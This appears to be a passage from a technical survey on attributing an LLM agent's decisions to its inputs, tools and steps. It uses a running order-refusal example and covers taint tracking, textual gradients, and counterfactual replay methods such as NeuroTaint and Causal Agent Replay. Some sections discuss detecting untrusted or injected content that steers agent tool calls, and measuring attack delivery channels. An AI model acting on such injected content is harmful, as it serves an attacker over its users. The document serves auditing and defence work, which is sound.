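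Xu and colleagues ask the second model a narrower question: how much of a given value survives in the output? Their system, PRISM, uses 25 labels that cover five levels of preservation and three forms of output (ordinary prose, structured data and executable code). The examples here apply the levels to the order agent:

| Level | What survives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The wording | The model copies the item's name into the check |
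| 3 | The meaning | "Forty euros each" becomes "40 euros per unit" |
| 2 | The main points | A long price list becomes a two-line summary |
| 1 | A signal | A product description becomes "taxable: yes" |
| 0 | Nothing visible | The shipping note leaves no trace |

Xu and colleagues developed the labels using 8,119 pairs of inserted values and model outputs, based on real Python programs. Three models from different companies labelled every pair, and a label counted if at least two agreed. Agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 0.72 on a sample of 200 pairs that two people also labelled. Only 7 per cent of the values left nothing visible in the output, so filtering out such values removes little on its own. When they used this filter to shorten backward slices in 295 files, the average reduction was 1.1 per cent, but it was 23.1 per cent in the 14 files where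 there was anything to cut.

The filter was more useful in combination with a model that traced the code from the output to the sensitive operation. On the 353 pairs, the combination reached 72.5 per cent precision (the share of reported links that were correct) and 93.6 per cent recall (the share of real links that it found). The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

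PRISM's F1 was 81.7 per cent, compared with 47.5 per cent for treating every value as a cause, but it missed about seven of the 110 real links.

PRISM's labels describe whether content appears in the output, which is not quite the same as influence. Four labels count as no connection, including one for cases where the model refuses on policy grounds. This makes sense for security, since the dangerous text goes no further. But if a sentence in the shipping note caused the model to refuse the order on policy grounds, PRISM would classify the note as unconnected to the output.

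### Matching meaning and judging the alternative

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a system that tries to detect both kinds of influence in recorded runs. It looks for paths from a source, meaning a tool whose results may contain untrusted content, to a sink, meaning a tool whose use could have security consequences. It distinguishes explicit influence, implicit influence, and reuse across sessions, in which an agent stores something in memory and a later session retrieves it.

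The basis is a provenance graph, a record of where data came from. Each node is a tool call with its arguments, labels and session, and each edge carries a label and a confidence score. When the agent writes to memory, NeuroTaint saves the labels with the stored text, and it restores them when a later session retrieves the text. A restored label isn't yet a finding. NeuroTaint waits until the agent calls a sink and then compares the call's arguments with every source that the graph connects to it, in four stages:

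1. It looks for an exact marker, a random code that it added to the source's text when the tool returned it.
2. It looks for overlapping wording.
3. It compares meanings, using a neural network that converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
4. It repeats the comparison with small pieces of the source, because one relevant sentence can get lost in a long web page.

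The first stage is the most reliable, but it changes what the agent reads, so it isn't available for a run recorded without markers. The second uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of symbols that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side:

$$\sigma = \frac{|\mathrm{LCS}(\text{source}, \text{argument})|}{\min(|\text{source}|, |\text{argument}|)}$$

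A score of 0.15 is normally enough for a match. Cai and colleagues set the threshold low because arguments tend to be short, but very short arguments can match unrelated text. If the comparison works character by character, the price "40" gets the maximum score of 1 against a shipping note that mentions 4 days and 10 boxes, because the note contains a 4 and, later, a 0.

If all four stages find nothing, NeuroTaint tests for implicit influence. It replaces the source's text in the agent's history with a neutral placeholder. Judging by the prompt that Cai and colleagues print, a language model then reads descriptions of the original and edited histories and predicts whether the agent would still make the same call. The model returns a yes or no, a confidence score and a reason. The confidence score is the model's own estimate, not a calibrated probability. Parts of the paper read as though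 the agent itself runs again, since the definition of implicit influence compares two executions and one example describes querying the agent a second time.

The test also removes sources one at a time. If the shipping note and a company handbook both called for a manager's approval, the agent would probably still request it with either one removed. Even a perfect judge would then conclude that neither document influenced the request.

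### What the benchmark scores measure

Cai and colleagues built a benchmark called TaintBench, with 20 scenarios for each of 20 agent frameworks. In 200 of the 400 scenarios the source is meant to influence the sink, and in the other 200 it is not. They ran each scenario five times and took a majority vote. NeuroTaint's F1 score was 0.928 and that of FIDES was 0.522. The table gives the number of real flows that each system found, grouped by the evidence needed to detect them:

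| Evidence needed | Scenarios | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact marker | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Overlapping wording | 45 | 45 | 36 |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 75 | 40 |
| Similar meaning in a small piece | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Judgement about the alternative | 40 | 37 | 17 |

The gap between NeuroTaint and FIDES is large, but FIDES is a weak baseline here. A detector that flagged all 400 scenarios would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667, which is higher than FIDES's. FIDES is designed to block actions during a run, but Cai and colleagues scored it as a detector. It flagged nothing on four of the frameworks, and without those four its F1 would still be only about 0.58. On two older benchmarks that label unsafe actions instead of influence, NeuroTaint and FIDES scored almost the same.

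NeuroTaint's false alarms are more worrying for an auditor. It wrongly flagged only one of 140 ordinary scenarios without influence, but it flagged all 14 scenarios in which the source only covered the same topic as the output. Search tools are meant to return documents on the same topic, so this situation is common in practice. If the retriever had also returned last year's price list, NeuroTaint might well have wrongly flagged it as an influence on the refusal.

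The labels come from the design of the scenarios. Two authors reviewed the templates and a selection of runs, but they did not set the labels by removing each source and rerunning the agent. A label can therefore be wrong when the agent's behaviour departs from the design. NeuroTaint's recall fell from 0.935 when the agent used GPT-4.1 mini to 0.547 when it used the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. Cai and colleagues suggest that the stronger model stopped some attacks before they reached a sink. In such a run the source did not influence the sink, but the benchmark still records a missed flow when a detector correctly reports nothing.

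### Getting a guarantee without a judge

For the recorded refusal, the conservative rule can exclude only sources that never entered the model's context, directly or through something derived from them. A judge can also exclude the shipping note, but it might be wrong. An investigator can exclude sources with the conservative graph, then use the judge to decide which of the rest to test first. *GIF* (2026) replaces the judge with a measurement. It slightly alters the numbers that represent a passage inside the model and records how much the probabilities of the possible outputs change. This requires access to the model's internals, and deleting the passage could have a large effect even if the slight change has a small one.

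Costa and colleagues describe another approach, proposed by Siddiqui and colleagues in 2024. An analysis first selects the messages that seem to have influenced a reply, and the model then rewrites the reply from those messages alone. If the selection leaves out the shipping note, the note's text can affect the new reply only through its effect on the selection. A poor selection may produce a worse reply, but the narrower label remains largely justified. However, that label applies only to the new reply, and the auditor has to explain the original refusal, which the model wrote with the note in its context.

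## Passing credit backward through a tool

A slice or a label can show that a document could have affected the refusal, but not how much it contributed. Inside a neural network, backpropagation measures the contribution of every input in one backward pass. Changing inputs one at a time takes a new run for each, and an agent's run may contain thousands of tokens, rows and arguments. A backward pass through the whole hybrid graph would therefore save a great deal of work.

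In the order example, the random draw of a token and the check's comparison with the limit both block credit from passing backward. Researchers have tried to get around these steps by differentiating the average outcome over many runs, approximating a derivative for ordinary code, or passing back written criticism instead of numbers.

### Credit for a random choice

The probability of a draw has a derivative, even though the draw itself does not. If the model writes quantity 3 in 80 per cent of runs, a small change to its input might make that 81 per cent, and the share of refused orders would change too. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) turned this idea into a general rule. A stochastic computation graph is a network of steps without cycles. Besides input nodes, it has deterministic nodes, which follow a fixed rule, and stochastic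 nodes, whose values come from a probability distribution that depends on earlier nodes. In the order agent, each token the model writes is a stochastic node and the check is a deterministic one. Some deterministic nodes are costs, the numbers to be explained. Here the cost is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval.

Let $\theta$ be any number inside the model. Its effect on the average total cost is

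$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{c} c\Bigr] = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{w}\Bigl(\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log p(w)\Bigr)\hat{Q}_w + \sum_{c}\frac{\partial c}{\partial\theta}\Bigr].$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over runs. The sum over $w$ is the score-function term, and it covers the random steps that $\theta$ reaches without passing through another random step. For each of these steps, $p(w)$ is the probability of the value drawn and $\hat{Q}_w$ is the total cost recorded downstream. The sum over $c$ is ordinary backpropagation through the costs that $\theta$ reaches with no random step in between. In the order agent, every route from $\theta$ to the verdict passes through a sampled token, so only the score-function term remains.

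Computing that term requires only one recorded number from the tool, its output. Let $x$ be the quantity the model writes and $f(x)$ the resulting cost, so that the average cost is the sum of $p(x)f(x)$ over the possible quantities. Because $f$ doesn't depend on $\theta$, differentiating changes only $p$. The derivative of $p$ equals $p$ times the derivative of $\log p$, so the result is the average of $f(x)$ times the derivative of $\log p(x)$. The tool's output may therefore jump from one value to another, and its code may run on another company's computers. Its answers may also vary by chance, with probabilities the investigator doesn't need to know.

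Suppose the user's request is vague, and the model writes quantity 3 with probability 0.8 and quantity 2 otherwise. Each unit costs 40 euros, so the check rejects only the order for 3. A neural network gives each token a score, or logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. With two options, the probability of writing 3 depends only on $z$, the logit for 3 minus the logit for 2, and equals $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

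| Quantity written | Probability | Derivative of log-probability | Cost | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The average product is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so raising $z$ by 0.1 would raise the chance of a refusal by about 0.016. Ordinary backpropagation can continue from $z$ into the model and reach every token of its input. The investigator can therefore measure how sensitive the refusal is to the shipping note through the note's effect on the quantity.

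The 0.16 assigns credit to the model's choice but does not explain how the tool works. If the check instead refused every order of more than two units, regardless of price, the calculation would still give 0.16. The 130-euro limit and the tax factor do not visibly enter the calculation.

The estimate is also correct only on average. At 60 euros a unit, the check refuses both orders, so the choice of quantity makes no difference and the true derivative is zero. Yet a single run with quantity 3 still gives 0.2, as it does at 40 euros. Runs with quantity 2 give −0.8, so the average approaches zero over many runs. But the estimates vary so much that an auditor, who has only one run, would need about 1,600 to bring the standard error down to 0.01.

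Weber, Heess and colleagues (2019), in *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs*, address this noise by replacing the recorded cost with the difference between two estimates. The critic estimates the expected cost after the choice, and the baseline (unrelated to the reference orders used for Shapley values) estimates it before the choice. For the order at 40 euros, accurate estimates would be 1 and 0.8, so writing 3 raised the chance of refusal by 0.2. At 60 euros both are 1, so the false credit disappears. The difference suits an auditor better than the raw estimate because it concerns the choice the model actually made. It also lets a training system compute gradients without finishing every run. But the critic must be trained on earlier runs, and it may be wrong about an unusual order.

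Subtracting a baseline doesn't always reduce the noise. Schulman and colleagues recommend using the average cost as the baseline and say this generally helps, but in the example at 40 euros it triples the standard deviation, from 0.08 to 0.24.

An investigator can include the price in the same formula by deliberately making it random. If the price is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 40 euros and a standard deviation of 4 euros, the check refuses 83 per cent of orders, and raising the mean by 1 euro increases that share by about 6 percentage points. With a standard deviation of 1 euro, the increase is about 0.02 percentage points. Both figures are correct and can be estimated from the tool's outputs alone, but the investigator has to decide how much variation in price is relevant and call the tool many times.

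### Derivatives for ordinary code

When the source code is available, an investigator can try to differentiate the tool. Ryan, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Fine Grained Dataflow Tracking with Proximal Gradients*, proposed this as an improvement on taint tracking, whose labels don't show how strong a dependence is and can remain after later steps cancel the dependence out.

Their method, proximal gradient analysis, replaces the infinitely small change in an ordinary derivative with a change to a nearby value. It builds on the proximal operator, a standard tool for functions with corners and jumps, which finds a point that makes the function small without moving far from the start:

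$$\operatorname{prox}_f(x) = \arg\min_y\Bigl(f(y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x-y\rVert^2\Bigr).$$

To trace influence, Ryan and colleagues look for the largest change in either direction, so they replace $f(y)$ with $-|f(x)-f(y)|$. The derivative is then the change in output divided by the distance moved, scaled by the size of the incoming derivative. For a single operation in the program, the algorithm works as follows:

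1. If none of the operation's inputs carries a derivative, return 0.
2. Otherwise, use the incoming derivative as a step size and run the operation at one, two, three, four and five steps from the current value.
3. Score each sample by how much the output changed, minus half the squared distance.
4. Take the sample with the best score and divide its change in output by the number of steps.

The method handles remainders well. For example, a program might multiply its input by a constant and then take the remainder on division by 4, with the input starting at 0. If the constant is 2, the samples are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, with remainders 2, 0, 2, 0 and 2. The first sample scores best, and the remainder rises by 2 over a distance of 2, so the slope is 1. If the constant is 4, the samples are 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, and every remainder is 0. The derivative is then 0, which is correct because a multiple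 of 4 never leaves a remainder.

Ryan and colleagues tested the method on seven programs that read files in formats such as JPEG and PDF. They established the true dependencies by altering each input byte in ten ways and recording which branch conditions changed. The table shows F1 scores for their method, for the best conventional taint tracker, and for Neutaint, a system that learns a copy of the program.

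| Program | Taint tracker | Proximal gradients | Neutaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| minigzip | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| djpeg | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| mutool | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.004 |
| xmllint | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| objdump | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| strip | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| size | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.11 |

Proximal gradients scored 20 percentage points higher than the taint tracker on average, and up to 33 points higher, with about 3 per cent more running time. The gain comes entirely from fewer false alarms. The taint tracker found a larger share of the real dependencies on all seven programs, for example 96 per cent against 86 on strip. An engineer looking for promising places to start would prefer proximal gradients. An auditor who wants to rule out the shipping note should prefer the taint tracker, because missing a dependency is worse for that purpose than raising a false alarm.

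The order check is a harder test, because its verdict flips only when the price falls to 36 euros, four steps below the actual price. Treat the whole check as one operation, with the verdict written as 1 or 0 as before, and move the price down in steps of one euro:

| Unit price (euros) | Change in verdict | Half the squared distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 38 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
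| 37 | 0 | 4.5 | −4.5 |
| 36 | 1 | 8 | −7 |
| 35 | 1 | 12.5 | −11.5 |

The best score goes to 39 euros, where the output is unchanged, so the derivative is 0. The algorithm samples the price that reverses the decision but discards it as too far away. A yes-or-no output can change by at most 1, so the distance penalty makes the algorithm miss any flip more than one step away. The unit also matters, because with prices in cents the flip is 389 steps away and none of the five samples would reach it.

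To save time, the software that Ryan and colleagues tested departs from the formula and returns the first nonzero slope it finds. They report that this picked the same values as the full calculation, but here the results would differ. In whole euros, the shortcut would find the flip at the fourth step and return a slope of a quarter per euro, which at least shows that the price matters. But the check sets its verdict inside an if statement, and the method sets to zero any derivative based on a sample that would take a different branch. Even with the shortcut, the method would therefore credit none of the refusal's text to the price. Ryan and colleagues left such dependencies for later work and excluded them from their test by comparing only runs that followed the same path.

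An investigator who can read the code can avoid the problem by differentiating the gap between the total and the limit, rather than the verdict. This works only if someone has already identified the comparison that mattered.

### A neural copy of the program

In *Neutaint*, She, Chen and colleagues (2019) differentiate a neural network instead of the program's code. They run the program on about 2,000 varied inputs, record the values that reach its branches, and train a small network to predict those values from the input bytes. A byte's influence is the sum of the absolute derivatives of all the predicted values with respect to that byte. Because the training runs take different branches, the network can learn dependencies that no single run contains.

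She and colleagues tested whether Neutaint could find the "hot" bytes, those that most affect a program's behaviour. They treated the fixed parts of each file format, such as headers, as the right answer. Neutaint averaged 68 per cent accuracy on six programs, 10 points better than the next tool, and the analysis was about 40 times faster. When Ryan and colleagues ran a similar test, Neutaint scored 64 per cent against 44 for proximal gradients. But in their own test of individual dependencies, Neutaint never scored above 0.12. The two teams share three members, so rivalry probably doesn't explain the low score. Neutaint summarises what tends to matter across many runs, which helps when choosing inputs to vary, but an auditor needs to know what mattered for one order.

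A neural copy of the order check's verdict would have a useful slope at 40 euros only if it were slightly wrong, because a perfect copy would be flat there, like the original. Training turns the sudden jump at 36.11 euros into a gradual rise whose width depends on the samples and the network, not on the check. The result is similar to randomising the price, except that the investigator no longer chooses the amount of smoothing directly.

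These methods also need inputs that can move up or down by a step, such as a price. Search queries and choices between documents can't, and most of what passes between an agent and its tools is text.

### Feedback in words

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, replaced the derivative with written criticism. Their method keeps the layout of backpropagation. The agent runs forward, and the software records which values went into which steps. An evaluation of the final result, which may come from a language model or from a program's tests, starts the backward pass. At each step, a language model receives the step's input, its output and the criticism of that output, and writes a criticism of the input. Another model call then rewrites whatever the engineer wants to improve, such as a prompt or a piece of code. For a value $v$ with loss $\mathcal{L}$, the rule is

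$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v} = \bigcup_{w} \nabla_f\Bigl(v, w, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}\Bigr),$$

where $w$ ranges over the values computed directly from $v$ and $\nabla_f$ is the model call that writes the criticism. Ordinary backpropagation adds up the contributions from different paths, while TextGrad collects the criticisms in a list. The rule needs one model call for every edge in the graph. Yuksekgonul and colleagues applied it to systems that contain simulators and code interpreters as well as language models, and call the gradients a metaphor. With GPT-4o, TextGrad raised the share of solved problems on a set of hard programming exercises to 36 per cent, from 31 per cent for the best earlier method.

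The backward pass needs a criticism to pass back, and an evaluator would have none here because the original refusal was correct. The method therefore suits an engineer repairing a faulty agent more than an auditor explaining a correct decision. Suppose instead that the price list is a year old and the real price is 30 euros. The true total is then 108 euros, and the agent should have approved the order.

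*LLM-AutoDiff* (Yin and Wang, 2025) gives rules for passing feedback back through tools, which have no prompt to rewrite. If a tool has one input, the feedback on its output passes to that input unchanged. If it has several, a language model reads the inputs, the output and the feedback, and decides how much of the feedback to assign to each input. When an agent calls the same tool repeatedly, each call's feedback keeps its position in the sequence, so that feedback on the third search is not applied to the first. The engineer can also add shortcuts that carry feedback directly from a late step to an early one.

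Passing criticism through a tool unchanged amounts to assuming that the tool's derivative is 1. If the quantity were fixed inside the check, leaving the price as the only input, the price would receive the criticism "the total is 36 euros too high" although it is only 10 euros too high. Dividing 36 by the tool's actual derivative, 3.6, would give the correct figure. The real check has two inputs, so a language model would divide the blame between price and quantity. It might do this correctly if it can work out the tax factor, but the rule doesn't require it to read the code.

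*FlowBot* (2026), a system that designs and tunes chains of model calls, explicitly replaces the chain rule with a prompt that tells a model to work out how one step's output should change so that the next step would do better. *Harness as an Asset* (2026) keeps more of the computation in code. When a generated result fails a programmed test, the test determines what is wrong and in which direction to correct it, and a language model estimates only the size of the correction. For the outdated price list, a test could establish that the total exceeds the limit and should come down, but it could not detect that the document was old.

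### Feedback that fades or reaches the wrong part

Criticism becomes less reliable as it passes back through a long chain of steps. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems* by lengthening a code-writing pipeline from 4 steps to 20. The extra steps only tidied or documented the code. TextGrad's feedback grew from about 2,000 tokens to more than 32,000, because each step kept the criticism it had received and added its own. Summarising the feedback at each step kept its length down but removed the details. The share of steps that improved after receiving feedback then fell from 36 to 5 per cent, as specific corrections turned into advice such as "improve code quality".

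Current models can read far more than 32,000 tokens, so length alone may be less of an obstacle than it was for the older models in these experiments. The loss of detail is harder to avoid because every step rewrites the message.

Textual equilibrium propagation replaces the long backward chain with a separate critic for each step. The critic first suggests changes to the step's prompt until it has no more to suggest. The system then makes further small edits and keeps those that don't reduce the whole pipeline's score on a validation set. With this method, the share of steps that improved fell only from 37 to 33 per cent as the pipeline grew. Replacing the chain makes the method robust, but it also removes the tracing, because a local critic can't connect the refusal with the price list four steps earlier.

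Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TextResNet*, keep the backward chain and try to send feedback to the right place. They describe three ways in which it goes wrong, all of which could happen with the outdated price list:

- In signal blockage, the criticism becomes vague on the way back. The search step receives "check your sources" instead of "find this year's price list".
- In downstream over-correction, a later step gets the blame for an earlier fault. The model that writes the final message learns to approve such orders, even though it reported the verdict faithfully.
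- In upstream pollution, a late mistake damages an early step that worked. If the check had returned "within limit" and the model had misreported it, the feedback might lead to changes in a perfectly good search query.

TextResNet changes both the forward and backward passes. In the forward pass, each step adds to its input instead of rewriting it, so the original material stays available. In the backward pass, a language model separates the current step's faults from faults in its input. If the fault is entirely in the current step, the system sends a stop message to the earlier steps. If it is entirely in the input, the system leaves the current step's prompt unchanged and passes the criticism back to the earlier steps. A scheduler then spends most of its effort on the steps that have accumulated the most criticism of their own faults.

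The scores below come from four benchmarks of question answering, code writing and retrieval. "No tuning" means a plain instruction to reason step by step.

| Benchmark | No tuning | TextGrad | Equilibrium propagation | TextResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 33.9 | 24.9 | 48.7 | 46.2 |
| BigCodeBench | 34.2 | 35.7 | 39.0 | 37.9 |
| PubMedQA | 57.3 | 57.0 | 62.0 | 60.3 |
| STARK-PRIME | 39.8 | 41.3 | 42.7 | 41.8 |

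TextGrad did worse than no tuning on two of the four. The two newer papers share two authors and print identical scores for the older methods, so they aren't independent evidence of TextGrad's weakness. Huang and colleagues also added their four changes to TextGrad one at a time. On HotpotQA, routing feedback to the right step raised the score by only 1 point once the other two changes to the forward and backward passes were in place, while the scheduler added 8.5 points. The scheduler depends on the separated feedback, but much of the improvement came from deciding where to focus effort.

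### Whether written feedback is a gradient

A numerical gradient predicts how the result will change when an input changes slightly, and anyone can check the prediction by making that change. The chain rule guarantees that correct local derivatives combine into a correct overall derivative. Written feedback also works backward from the result through the recorded steps, but it replaces each local derivative with a language model's opinion, and sensible opinions about individual steps need not combine into a correct one about the whole. It also has no equivalent of a zero gradient, so a model asked how to improve the shipping note will probably suggest something even if changing the note would not affect the result.

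Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the gradient analogy with experiments and case studies in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. They found that textual gradient methods often improve performance, but that the analogy doesn't accurately explain how the methods behave. Better scores are therefore poor evidence that the feedback has traced a cause.

A more direct test introduces a fault at a known place and checks whether the feedback identifies it. Huang and colleagues shuffled the outputs of the first step in their HotpotQA pipeline among different questions, so that later steps received sensible text about the wrong subject. At the last step, TextResNet attributed the error to the step's input rather than its prompt in 96 per cent of cases. This is encouraging because the researchers knew the cause, but the fault was always in the input, so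 a system that always attributed errors to the input would have scored 100 per cent.

In *TRACE*, Zhao, Misra and Pandey (2026) planted errors such as an outdated procedure, a missing document or a misleading tool description in 60 synthetic runs of a business agent. In one example, the agent's instructions require a special review only for invoices above 50,000 dollars, although the company has lowered the threshold to 25,000. The agent processes an invoice for 45,000, every tool works without an error, and an audit later objects. The failure should be traced to the instruction file, which the agent read at the second of seven steps.

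TRACE starts from the difference between what the user expected and what the agent did. A language model reads the whole record in one pass, working back from the response, and names the step that introduced the error. It identified the correct step in 72.7 per cent of the runs (95 per cent confidence interval 59 to 85). On ten complex runs, Zhao and colleagues compared this with a TextGrad-style method that classified each step separately as having introduced, passed on or amplified the error. The single pass found the right step in four runs and the step-by-step method in two. Ten runs are too few to settle which is better, but the researchers' explanation for the difference is convincing. In the order example, the old price appears in the document and in the argument of the check, and it affects the total, the verdict and the message. A model that looks at any one of these alone will find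 something wrong, but it has to compare them to find where the error began.

Tools were the hardest component to identify. The single pass named the right type of component for every fault in an instruction file or system prompt, but for only 66.7 per cent of the nine tool faults. A failed database query may come from a bad description of the tool or from bad guidance that the agent read earlier, and the two look the same in the record. The method also relies on the agent naming its sources in its written reasoning, so it would have less evidence if the agent did not mention the price list.

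In a later stage, another model reads the instruction files and documents and proposes a repair. It chose both the right kind of change and the right file in 82 per cent of runs, more often than the first stage found the right step. Even when the first stage blamed the wrong step, the proposed repair was correct about two thirds of the time, so an agent can improve after a wrong diagnosis.

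## Rerunning the agent with one step changed

When a language model reads a record and identifies one step as the cause, its answer is only a hypothesis. An investigator can test it by changing that step and rerunning the agent from there. In the order example, the investigator changes the unit price in the price list from 40 euros to 35. The model passes 35 to the check, the check computes 3 × 35 × 1.2 = 126 euros and returns "within limit", and the agent approves the order. This shows that the price list mattered to the refusal, and the investigator didn't have to read any code to find out.

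This approach works even if every part of the agent is opaque. If another company's pricing service computes the total, the investigator can intercept its answer of 144 and give the agent 126 instead. The investigator can also test a change of five euros despite the comparison that blocked the gradient. Reruns also detect implicit influence. If the investigator deletes the shipping note and the agent still refuses every time, the note probably made no difference. Slices and labels could not settle this once the model had read the note.

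Records of finished runs, even thousands of them, are a poor substitute for rerunning the agent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, examined 24,000 runs from a benchmark of attacks on agents. Of the 9,199 runs in which the attack worked, 84.9 per cent had received the malicious text in a service's response. But 84.6 per cent of the tasks that the researchers could classify delivered the attack that way, so the high share is not evidence that service responses are the most dangerous channel. After adjustment, the odds of a successful attack were 1.15 times as high for service responses as for local files, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data show no clear difference.

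### A run as a structural causal model

A structural causal model lists the variables in a system and gives each one a rule that computes it from the variables that directly influence it. Chance enters as outside randomness, meaning inputs such as a random seed that no earlier step determines. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes an agent's run in this way. Before step $k$, the language model receives a state $s_k$, which contains its instructions, the tool descriptions and the full message history. The rules are

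$$a_k \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_k), \qquad o_k = \text{the tool's result for } a_k, \qquad y = Y(\tau).$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model, $a_k$ is the output it draws, and $Y$ is a function that gives the whole trajectory $\tau$ a score between 0 and 1. For the order, the variables have these values:

| Variable | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| $a_1$ | A search of the company's documents |
| $o_1$ | The price list (40 euros) and the shipping note |
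| $a_2$ | A check with quantity 3 and price 40 |
| $o_2$ | "over limit" |
| $a_3$ | A message refusing the order |
| $y$ | 1, for a refusal |

An intervention, written $do(\cdot)$, overrides the rule for one variable and leaves the other rules in place. When the investigator sets $o_1$ to a list with a price of 35 euros, the model and the check work as before and respond to the new price. Old records with a price of 35 euros could not replace this test, because those orders would also differ in their items and quantities.

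Shah's open-source tool, also called Causal Agent Replay, implements five interventions. After each of them, the agent decides all later steps again.

| Operation | What the investigator does | Example from the order |
|---|---|---|
| do_resample | Has the same model draw an output again | The model rewrites the check request |
| do_action | Dictates the model's output | The check request has a price of 35 |
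| do_observation | Replaces a tool's result | The verdict becomes "within limit" |
| do_context | Edits the history before a step | The shipping note disappears |
| do_policy | Uses a different model from that step on | Another model reads the documents |

The variable changed determines which links the experiment tests. Changing the price in the documents tests every link from the list to the refusal. Forcing a check at 35 euros leaves out the model's reading of the list, and replacing the verdict tests only whether the final message reports it faithfully.

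A single rerun is rarely enough, because the model samples its outputs at random. Shah runs the agent forward many times after each intervention and reports the share of bad outcomes with a confidence interval. If 16 out of 20 reruns ended in a refusal, the 95 per cent interval would be about 58 to 92 per cent.

### The point of commitment

To find the step that caused a failure, Causal Agent Replay uses do_resample, which changes nothing but the luck of one decision. Take again the vague request for which the model writes quantity 3, which the check refuses, in 80 per cent of runs and quantity 2 in the rest. Suppose that the search always finds the same documents and that the model always reports the verdict correctly. After a recorded refusal, new draws would have these effects:

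| Step the model draws again | Share of reruns refused | Change from the recorded run |
|---|---|---|
| Search request | 80% | −20 points |
| Check request | 80% | −20 points |
| Final message | 100% | 0 |

The search request did not influence the quantity, but its effect is as large as the check request's, because after repeating the search the agent also writes the check request again. If a later step matters, every step before it will appear to matter too. Shah therefore attributes the failure to the latest step whose effect is still distinguishable from zero. He calls this the point of commitment, because resampling the steps after it no longer corrects the outcome. Here it is the check request, where the model chose the quantity.

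The answer can depend on the number of reruns. If the model misreported the verdict in 1 per cent of its messages, 20 reruns would probably show no effect at the final message, but 1,000 would probably show one, and the message would then be to blame under the rule.

New draws also can't measure the influence of a step at which the model always does the same thing. In the original order, the user asked for exactly 3 units and the list gave a clear price. Almost every rerun would end in a refusal, so the measured effect of every step would be close to zero. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) points out that such a zero means the influence wasn't measured, not that there was none. To explain a predictable decision, an auditor has to impose a different value, such as the price of 35 euros.

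When a failure requires two steps to go wrong together, the effects measured by rerunning each step can add up to more than the total effect. Shah built a synthetic model with two such steps and a third that has no effect. His figures imply that each of the two goes wrong 30 per cent of the time, so a fresh run fails with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the run to be explained, both went wrong. Redrawing the earlier step also redraws the later one, which lowers the chance of failure from 1 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing only the later step lowers it from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, but the total effect to be explained is only 0.91.

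Shah uses the Shapley value to divide the 0.91 among the steps. The value $v(S)$ is the probability of a bad outcome when the steps in $S$ keep their recorded actions and the model draws the others again. Keeping one faulty step's action raises this probability from 0.09 to 0.3 if the other faulty step's action is not yet kept, and from 0.3 to 1 if it is. Each faulty step's exact share is the average of these two increases, 0.21 and 0.70, which is 0.455. By sampling random orders of the steps, Shah estimated shares of 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, with a sum of 0.909 compared with the exact 0.91.

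These tests show that the calculations recover a cause the researcher planted. Shah's demonstrations use mocked tools, stand-ins that return reproducible results, and he leaves real tools with side effects out of scope. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that Shah validated the method on only two synthetic models and did not report how often a replayed run matches the original.

### Total and direct effects

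Causal Agent Replay measures a total effect, which includes any effect that a change has through later steps. To measure a direct effect, the investigator changes one step and holds the steps between it and the outcome at their recorded values. For the order, the investigator changes the price list to 35 euros but keeps the recorded check at 40 and the verdict "over limit". The model then writes its final message again. If the model still refuses, the price list influenced the refusal only through the check.

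Mahale uses a chain of four steps to show how much the choice of measure matters. Each step takes the value 0 or 1. Steps 1 and 3 are coin flips with no connection to the outcome. Step 2, a retrieval, is also a coin flip. Step 4, a tool call, copies step 2's value nine times out of ten and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of steps 2 and 4. In the recorded run both were 1, so the outcome was 1.

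| Step | Total effect, new chance draws | Total effect, original chance draws | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no influence) | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (retrieval) | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 3 (no influence) | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 (tool call) | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

If the later steps use new random draws, the useless step 1 gets the same score as the retrieval. Mahale proves that this holds for every possible run of the chain, so no number of reruns would distinguish them. If the later steps reuse their original random draws, the useless steps correctly score zero. This reuse is hard to arrange with a real language model once its input has changed.

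Even then, a step with a score of zero may still have had influence. In the one run in ten where the tool call reverses the retrieval's value, one of the two values is always 1 and the other 0. The outcome is then 0.5 whatever the retrieval returns, so the retrieval's total effect is zero, although its direct effect has a size of 0.25.

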